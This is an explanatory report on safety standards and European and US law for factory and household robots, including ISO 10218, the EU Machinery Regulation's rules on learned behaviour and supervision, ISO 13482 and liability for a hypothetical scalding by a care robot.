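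The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the standard contains a table linking its clauses to the 2006 directive. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the standard after January therefore has to check whether the Official Journal also lists it under the new Regulation.

### Who has to do what

A robot arm has no specific task on its own, so European law treats it as partly completed machinery. Its maker has to assess the risks, meet the relevant requirements and supply assembly instructions. The integrator, which combines the arm with a gripper, a program and perhaps a fence, is legally the manufacturer of the finished machine. It has to assess the risks of the whole machine, compile the technical documentation, declare that the machine complies and attach the CE marking, the EU's sign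 of compliance. A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use has the same duties. The user, usually an employer, has to run and maintain the machine properly and protect its workers under national workplace law.

Under the Regulation, an importer that sells a robot under its own brand becomes its manufacturer. A humanoid that lacks only the software for its maker's intended job counts as a complete machine, so the maker cannot pass the integrator's duties to a customer by selling it without a control policy. The Regulation does not cover machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so some humanoids that research institutions buy could be exempt.

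### What changed in ISO 10218

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for integrators. The previous edition dates from 2011, and the revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

The 2011 edition of Part 1 set one general performance level, d, for the safety functions of every robot. The new edition lists each safety function with its trigger and required result. The additions include an interlock against unintended restarts and limits on stopping time and distance. The robot must also hold its position safely when the power fails.

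The required level now depends on the robot's class. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kilograms that pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only level b, whose upper limit on dangerous failures per hour is ten times that of level d. Every other robot is in Class II and needs level d. Since a 5-kilogram pot weighs about 49 newtons, almost any arm that can carry a full pot will be in Class II. The classes cover only the arm, so the integrator has to assess a knife in the gripper separately.

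Both parts of the standard add cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer and the integrator must assess whether an attacker could endanger people through the robot's network connection. If so, they must add protections such as user authentication and encryption. The standard also requires a checksum for the safety settings, a number calculated from them that changes if anyone alters them. A technician can use it to confirm that a software update has not changed the speed limit.

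Part 1 now covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the instructions do not intend but that predictable human behaviour may lead to. A typical example is a worker who reaches into a running cell to straighten a box. In Part 2, the list of tasks that an integrator must consider has grown from 10 to 22 and includes software integration, changes to the application and disposal. The longer list is an improvement because it covers more of the occasions when people approach a robot, and many robot deaths happen during maintenance.

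Part 2 also includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the source of the contact limits and the protective distance described earlier. The integrator now has to measure the force and pressure of any permitted contact, and specifically assess contact with the face and head.

The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which covers the robot, the workpiece, the task program and the surrounding machines. A light, slow arm may be safe beside a person when it passes foam blocks but dangerous when it passes sharp-edged sheet metal, so a buyer can't rely on the word "collaborative" in a sales brochure.

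Some annexes of ISO 10218 are normative, meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with them, and others only inform:

| Content | Location | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety functions, their triggers and results | Part 1, Annex C | Yes |
| Test for Class I robots | Part 1, Annex E | Yes |
| Minimum performance levels for applications | Part 2, Annex C | Yes |
| Calculation of the protective distance | Part 2, Annex L | Yes |
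| Force and pressure limits for 29 body regions | Part 2, Annex M | No, but the main text refers to them |
| Method for measuring contact | Part 2, Annex N | No, but measuring is compulsory |
| Methods for checking each requirement | Part 1, Annex G, and Part 2, Annex H | No, but checking is compulsory |

The force limits are informative, not mandatory, so an integrator can adopt the lower values that newer pain studies suggest. Two careful integrators could therefore allow different speeds for the same arm.

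### Robots that drive or walk

ISO 10218 covers an arm that rides on a mobile platform, but not the hazards of the platform's movement. It also excludes consumer products for the home, medical robots and service robots that deal with the public. Two further standards would fill part of the gap:

| Factory robot | Standard for the arm | International standard for moving around |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | ISO 10218 | Not needed |
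| Arm on a stable wheeled base | ISO 10218 | ISO 26058-1, working draft in June 2026 |
| Humanoid or other balancing robot | ISO 10218, if the arms fit its definition | ISO 25785-1, committee draft in June 2026 |

A committee draft is one stage beyond a working draft, but both still need further rounds of comments and votes. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports a guide's finding that, of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none had been published by September 2026.

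ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes the planned scope of ISO 25785-1. The standard would cover robots that need active control to stay balanced, with any number of legs, wheels and arms. It would exclude robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone steers from another building, even though that robot can fall on a worker just as easily.

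ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* gives ISO 26058-1 a similar scope, except that it does not include balancing robots. Both drafts apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which would rule out the convenience store where AgiBot ran its robots. Neither covers the dangers of loads such as acid or molten metal. Each is the first part of a series, and later, separate second parts will cover integrating the robots into a workplace.

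### The United States and China

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry body, publishes R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218. Mattalian's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with an A3 standards expert, discusses the current edition, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. A3 has a separate series for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, whose first two parts address manufacturers and integrators. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the third part, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, completes the series by setting out what users have to do in daily operation. ISO's equivalent is still a draft.

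These standards are voluntary, and no federal workplace rule deals specifically with robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Employers must also follow OSHA's general rules on machine guards and lockout. A voluntary standard can be evidence in a dispute that the industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it. Factory robots need no official approval before they are sold, though an injured worker may sue the manufacturer.

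China has compulsory national standards, numbered GB, and recommended ones, numbered GB/T. Its industry ministry set up a committee for humanoid robot standards in late 2025, and a framework followed in early 2026. The framework sets out plans for standards on components, whole robots, applications, and safety and ethics, but does not itself contain a safety test that a humanoid has to pass.

### Learned behaviour under the Machinery Regulation

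The Machinery Regulation has special rules for autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", besides the limit on their task and movement space mentioned earlier. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that may arise as the behaviour evolves as intended. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

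Other rules apply to every machine with such software. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A log of the safety software versions installed after the sale must go back five years, which would help investigators find out which version was running when someone was hurt.

For most machines, including ordinary robot arms, the manufacturer checks compliance itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists learned safety functions among six categories that an independent body must assess instead. One example is a neural network that detects people and triggers the protective stop. A VLA that only packs boxes does not need outside assessment, and if the people detector is built into the robot, only the detector needs it. A company can therefore check compliance itself and sell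 a robot with a learned policy, provided that conventional safety functions control the risks. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep machine learning out of those functions.

Whether a system needs independent assessment depends on the term "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, argues that the term covers trained models in general, because their behaviour evolved during training even if they no longer learn. On a narrower reading, it covers only systems that continue to learn after the sale, so a people detector with fixed software could avoid independent assessment. The Regulation's references to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" somewhat support the narrower reading. The broader reading protects people better, because a detector that misses a crouching worker is equally dangerous whether or not it is still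 learning.

### Supervisors and unsupervised machines

Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor must be able to get a complete and accurate view of the machine and its working area, but does not have to watch all the time. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A robot supervised over a network would therefore have to stop if it lost its connection.

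The supervisor may use the function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. An operator who takes over the arm to finish a difficult grasp does more than that, and probably counts as a driver under the Regulation, whose definition includes people who guide a machine by remote control. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no valid signal arrives within a set time. An autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, whoever gives the orders. Depending on its risks, it must also work inside a protected zone, detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both.

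An unsupervised machine must also give a warning by sound or light if a fault could endanger people. Manufacturers must avoid monitoring tasks that require lengthy concentration, which counts against having a worker watch a reliable robot all day in case it makes a mistake.

### When the AI rules arrive

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to add a second set of requirements. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that plan. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, summarises the changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules for high-risk AI inside products now apply from 2 August 2028, and the rules for the other high-risk systems listed in the Act apply from 2 December 2027. The high-risk requirements for machinery will be only in the Machinery Regulation.

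The European Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply to learning robots without these requirements for about 18 months from January 2027. The guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the delegated acts have to reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, but that this depends on what the Commission writes.

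### A packing arm whose policy keeps changing

Suppose an integrator installs an arm like the UR10e at a packing table in a German factory. A VLA controls it, workers give it spoken instructions, and the developer updates the VLA every month. An assessor can check some properties once and rely on them after each update, but not others:

| Property | Does the check survive a new policy? |
|---|---|
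| Protective stop, speed limit and position limits | Yes, because they work whatever the policy commands |
| Grip during a power failure | Yes, for the grippers and loads tested |
| Contact force below the limits | Yes, if speed, load and tool shape stay within the tested range |
| Packing the right item without crushing it | No |
| Declining to hand a worker an open box cutter | No |

The first three rows describe a separate safety layer, which an assessor can analyse using known failure rates and deliberately introduced faults. The policy cannot be analysed this way, and each monthly update would restart the count of test hours needed to show that it is reliable. Certifiers therefore have to rely on a layer that the policy cannot bypass or reconfigure, such as the light curtain and safety controller in the Siemens humanoid cell.

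A request for a box cutter is foreseeable misuse, so the integrator must address it even though nobody can certify the decisions of the vision-language-action model (VLA). The dependable solution is to keep box cutters out of the arm's reach. This is easier in a factory than in a home because the integrator can list everything that arrives at the table. The safety layer also does not prevent hazards from the parcel's contents. If the arm packs a damaged battery among paper, a fire may start hours later even if every movement stayed within the safety limits.

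The EU Machinery Regulation gives the manufacturer's duties to anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. A change counts only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, so monthly updates that the manufacturer planned are excluded. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and it must require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. For example, a factory takes on the manufacturer's duties if its own engineers retrain an arm to cut boxes open with a blade, the manufacturer did not foresee this use, and the new hazard requires a guard that alters the safety control system.

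An unplanned update that makes the arm clumsier increases the risk, but it is not legally a substantial modification if it requires no new protective device. A careful integrator would therefore list the tools, objects and instructions it has tested, and repeat those tests after each update even where the law does not clearly require it.

The new EU definition of a safety component for the AI Act leaves a similar gap. Software performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation or convenience. A VLA offered purely to automate packing would not be a safety component, even if workers came to rely on it to avoid their hands. The integrator has to identify that reliance in the risk assessment.

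### Voluntary standards or binding rules

Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, wants the United States to stay with voluntary standards. Le Fil Robotique reports that Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, asked policymakers to prefer industry-led safety frameworks to binding regulation. She proposed building on existing work at ISO, the standards organisation ASTM, and NIST, the US government's measurement institute. The outlet points out that Agility also has a commercial interest in shaping the standards before regulation fixes them.

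Europe's stability rule supports Johnson's case. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over and prescribes anchoring for those that are not, which makes little sense for a robot that has to walk. When the state of the art cannot meet a requirement, the Regulation says the manufacturer must come as close as possible. But there is no published standard for walking robots, so nobody can say in advance how close is close enough, and large companies can handle that uncertainty more easily than small ones.

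Voluntary standards are not necessarily faster than legislation. Fourteen years passed between the last two editions of ISO 10218, while the EU adopted the Machinery Regulation in 2023 and will apply it less than four years later. Voluntary standards also put a careful manufacturer at a disadvantage if a competitor saves money by ignoring them, and the workers at risk of injury don't choose which manufacturer's robots they work with.

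Binding law can also require manufacturers to report dangerous products. Under the Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must immediately inform the authorities if it endangers people. A voluntary standard creates no such duty, so incidents like the one alleged at Figure AI may become public only if somebody goes to court.

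The European system already combines binding rules with voluntary standards that supply the details. For robots that work unsupervised, the case for binding rules is strongest for incident reporting, clear responsibility and independent assessment of learned safety functions. Force limits and test methods are better left to standards, because the evidence behind them is still changing.

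## Standards and law for robots in homes

In a factory, an integrator assesses the robot's workplace, an employer trains the people around it, and fences or rules keep everyone else out. In a home, the owner unpacks the robot, nobody assesses the rooms where it will work, and people move the furniture around. Sometimes the only people there are asleep, ill or very young. An ISO working draft describes industrial robots as working in places with restricted or no public access, and service robots as usable by people of "any age or ability".

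### Factory assumptions that fail at home

Factory standards usually assume that people approach a robot at 1.6 metres per second. The UR10e in the earlier example needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop. In that time, an adult walking at the assumed speed covers 0.64 metres, while a four-year-old running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres. The protective distance therefore grows from about 1.2 to 1.7 metres. The robot also has to check under the table before it moves, because a distance based on approach speed does not protect a toddler who is already sitting there.

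The contact limits protect against pain where the robot touches someone, but not against a fall. Suppose a person weighing 60 kilograms stands still with their weight centred 10 centimetres in front of their heels. A steady push on the chest, 1.2 metres above the floor, tips them backwards once it exceeds 60 × 9.81 × 0.1/1.2, or about 49 newtons. The limit for a steady push on the chest is 140 newtons, almost three times as much. A healthy adult would step back, but a frail person might fall and break a hip.

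The contact limits include no values for animals, including pets. A robot that stops for every small moving shape will stop whenever a cat walks past, but if the manufacturer programs it to ignore such shapes, it may also ignore a crawling baby.

### ISO 13482, old and new

The main international standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers in particular mobile servant robots, which might fetch a cup; physical assistant robots, which support a person's movements; and person carriers. It follows the order of protection described at the beginning.

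ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the public draft of the standard's second edition, covers service robots in general, whether stationary, mobile or worn on the body, for both personal and professional use. It drops the first edition's clauses on person carriers and adds cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. It excludes toys and medical robots, as well as cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards.

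Several of the draft's clauses cover matters important for an unsupervised robot, including power failure, restarting, carrying loads and "autonomous decisions and actions". A binding annex specifies how well the safety functions must perform. The draft would cover a robot that clears tables even if it walked on two legs, although the stability clauses were not written specifically for humanoids.

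The draft also refers to ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machines. The standard's factory data may not fit a household, so a footnote in the draft requires anyone who uses the figures to consider whether they suit the robot's users, especially children and elderly people. The footnote gives no alternative figures, so the manufacturer has to find or measure them.

Pets and property are less prominent in the new text. According to BSI, the British standards body, the 2014 edition includes domestic animals and property where appropriate. The scope of the 2024 draft mentions neither and is "limited primarily to human safety". A manufacturer could therefore follow the new edition closely and still give too little attention to hazards such as scalding a dog or flooding a floor.

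ISO registered the final draft of the second edition of *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* for formal approval in July 2025. According to ISO's catalogue entry, the draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026, and the 2014 edition remained current. Publication of the second edition since then is unconfirmed, so a manufacturer would need to check its status before relying on it in December 2026.

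### IEC 63682 and UL 3300

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical products, is preparing a separate standard for household robots, IEC 63682, as part of its IEC 60335 series on household appliances. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German electrical engineering association, describes a draft that was open for comment until 15 July 2026. The draft deals with the foreseeable hazards that robotics adds to appliances and that "all persons" may encounter. It includes battery-powered robots but covers only indoor use, as DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) also notes.

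BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances* appears to be an earlier proposal for the same standard. It excludes vacuum cleaners, which have their own standard, so the new standard would be aimed at machines such as a kitchen arm or a tidying robot.

UL 3300 is an American and Canadian standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Its scope includes commercial robots that can keep working without help from an instructed or skilled person, according to UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025). An instructed person is someone an expert has taught about the hazards, so the standard is meant for robots used around people without that training.

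UL 3300 requires that robots not endanger people or their surroundings in normal use or foreseeable misuse. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* lists mobility, the handling of external objects and the class of user among the matters that need safeguards. The organization's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) says the standard covers robots used by or near consumers, but the article's examples are restaurants, grocery shops and banks.

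| Standard | Robots covered | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Current in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Personal and professional service robots | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| IEC 63682 | Indoor robots for household and similar use | Draft, open for comment until July 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Service robots used by or near consumers, including commercial ones | Published |

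A home humanoid could fall under all of these standards. UL 3300 applies in addition to the standard for a product's ordinary function, so a robot that heats food would also need to meet the requirements for heating appliances.

### Criticism of the revision

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the revision of ISO 13482 leaves out the hardest part of living with a robot. In a May 2026 interview in IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, Lee says that a robot changes what people do and people in turn change what the robot perceives and does next, so safety depends on the two together.

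For example, a resident who tests the bathwater with an elbow may stop after the robot has got the temperature right for a month. A mistake would then be more dangerous than at the start, even though the robot has not changed. A single-afternoon test with a new user would not reveal this.

Lee accepts that the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but objects that it "stops short of binding compliance criteria, test methods, or enforcement mechanisms" for hazards arising from the relationship. Lee also rejects the remedy of restricting the robot to well-defined conditions, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home.

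The revision does include some limits and tests. The 2024 draft has binding requirements for safety functions, and its clause on autonomous decisions includes a part on verification and validation. Enforcement is a matter for the law rather than for ISO. But general verification of a robot's decisions is different from a test of how a household changes over months, and Lee's criticism of that gap is convincing.

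A numerical limit might still be premature, since nobody knows how quickly people stop checking a robot's work or how much this raises the risk. A committee could begin by requiring long trials that record whether residents still make their own checks. Lee complains that the working groups do not systematically include older adults, who are often the intended users of care robots. The groups could address this without further research.

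The committee does not appear to have replied publicly. A reply is also unlikely to change the text, because national standards bodies can approve or reject a final draft but not rewrite it.

In June 2026 IEEE approved a project, P7027, on long-term relationships with robots in homes and schools. The planned *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction* will cover risks including emotional dependency and confusion between robots and human caregivers. It will mainly address social harm rather than burns and falls.

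*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or ethical and social questions.

### Which European safety law applies

It is unclear whether the EU Machinery Regulation applies to household robots. The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. The low-voltage law covers direct current only from 75 volts, so it does not cover a robot with a 48-volt battery. But the radio-equipment law has no minimum voltage, and almost every home robot has Wi-Fi, so the exclusion may still apply.

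The 2006 machinery directive excludes household appliances only if they are covered by low-voltage law, so a 48-volt household robot falls under the directive. The exclusion changes in January 2027, and a Wi-Fi connection could then take the same robot out of machinery law if it counts as a household appliance.

The Regulation does not define "household appliance". The European Commission's guide to the older directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping tasks such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and does not extend the exclusion to gardening machines or tools for home repairs. A robot sold to wash dishes fits this description better than one that also mows the lawn, repairs shelves and helps people out of bed.

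Standards committees also have not settled whether to treat home robots as machinery or as appliances. The draft of ISO 13482 has annexes that link it to EU machinery law, which suggests that its committee expects service robots to fall under that law. IEC 63682, however, belongs to a series on appliances.

The classification matters because the Machinery Regulation has detailed rules on learned behaviour, remote supervision and records of safety decisions. Radio-equipment law has only a general requirement to protect people, domestic animals and property. It protects pets more explicitly than machinery law does, but does not require the robot to stay within a defined task and movement space. A cautious manufacturer would meet both sets of requirements.

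The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers risks to consumers that more specific EU laws do not. Manufacturers have to consider foreseeable use, the needs of children, older people and people with disabilities, and any functions that learn or evolve. They must also report accidents in which their product caused death or serious harm to health. If they recall a product, they generally have to offer consumers a choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

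Manufacturers could carry out many robot recalls through software updates. A manufacturer might disable the bath-running function in every home overnight, which is much faster than collecting the robots. If it instead retrains the policy that controls the robots, it has to repeat its tests on the new version.

### Who pays under European law

Product safety law is meant to prevent accidents, while product liability law determines who pays after one. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so the 1985 directive still covers a robot placed on the market in November 2026.

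Both directives make a manufacturer liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The new directive states that software is a product, which the old one left uncertain. The developer of a vision-language-action model can therefore be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer if a defect in the model makes the robot defective. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a robot is still liable for defects in the robot.

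Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users and the effect of the product's ability, if any, to learn after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

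A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. This exception is sensible for a robot whose control policy changes every month.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect, the link or both are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

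The Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property other than the robot. An injured pet would probably count as damaged property.

### Recalls and liability in the United States

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does not approve household robots before sale. Companies must report to the agency within 24 hours of learning that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency can order a recall after a hearing, but companies usually agree to one voluntarily. If a product poses an imminent hazard, the agency can ask a court to have it seized.

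The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can write compulsory standards, but it must rely on a voluntary one if that would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to follow it. *CPSC Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021) records that two staff members took part in meetings in 2021 on the scope of UL 3300, which it describes as a potential voluntary standard.

The CPSC also collects injury records from a sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments, including records of accidents at home, which the workplace data described earlier leave out. As with the workplace death records, a search for "robot" would find only accidents whose short descriptions contain the word. The agency usually has to notify a company before publishing information that identifies the company's product, which can delay warnings to other owners.

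State law decides most claims for compensation. In most states, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, and courts also consider whether the product's design and warnings were adequate. Courts disagree about whether software alone is a product, but this matters less when the software controls a physical robot.

In July 2026, the US barred new foreign-made humanoids and other advanced mobile robots from its market for national security reasons rather than to prevent injuries (Le Fil Robotique, *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage*, 2026).

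### A scalding while the family is out

Suppose that in 2027 a family in the EU buys a robot that its manufacturer advertises for the care of older people. While the family is out, an 84-year-old woman asks it for a warm bath. The robot fills the tub with 60 °C water and tells her it is ready. She gets in, cannot get out quickly and is severely burned, although the robot never touched her and every part of it worked.

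The draft of ISO 13482 addresses the hazard of scalding bathwater most directly in its clause on autonomous decisions. Its clause on extreme temperatures is grouped with noise and radiation under emissions, which suggests that it concerns heat from the robot itself. The draft also refers to ISO 13732-1, but that standard's burn thresholds are for hot solid surfaces rather than water. A manufacturer therefore has to identify the bathwater hazard in its own risk assessment.

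Building rules can be more specific than robot standards. In England, the hot water supply to a bath in a new home must be designed so that the water cannot exceed 48 °C. Older homes often have no such limit, so a robot's manufacturer cannot rely on the plumbing. The robot should measure the water temperature itself and not announce that the bath is ready if the water is too hot.

**Liability.** Under the new Directive, the woman could claim compensation from the manufacturer and, if the robot came from outside the EU, from its importer. She would argue that buyers can expect a care robot not to prepare a scalding bath. If the planning model was defective, its developer could be liable too. The terms of use cannot exclude this liability.

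The manufacturer would owe her the same amount even if the family had set the boiler too high, although it might be able to recover part of the money from the family under national law. Her compensation could fall if she was at fault, for instance if she had read a clear warning and ignored it. It would be harder to blame her for trusting a robot that had prepared a safe bath every day for a month.

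In some member states, the manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence looks weak, since scalding is a well-known hazard and researchers have repeatedly shown that models fail to detect household dangers.

**The record.** Her case may depend on data that the robot or its manufacturer holds:

| Disputed point | Useful record |
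|---|---|
| What she asked for | The instruction as the robot transcribed it |
| How hot the water was | Temperature readings with times, or proof that the robot took none |
| Why the robot said the bath was ready | The plan and the result of any safety check |
| Whether an update caused the mistake | Software versions and the date of each change |
| Whether a person approved the bath | The remote operator's log |
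| Whether the manufacturer knew of the danger | Complaints and near misses from other homes |

If the robot counts as an appliance, the Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions does not apply. Even if the duty applies, it covers only software that performs a safety function, so the robot might keep no record of the water temperature its planning software chose. A buyer should ask what the robot stores, for how long and who can read it.

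Video would be valuable evidence, but few people want a camera recording in their bathroom. Investigators could answer most of these questions without video, from a log of instructions, temperatures and software versions. After an accident, the robot should lock that log so that neither routine deletion nor an update can erase it, and give the resident or her family a copy. Without a copy, they would have to ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose the log.
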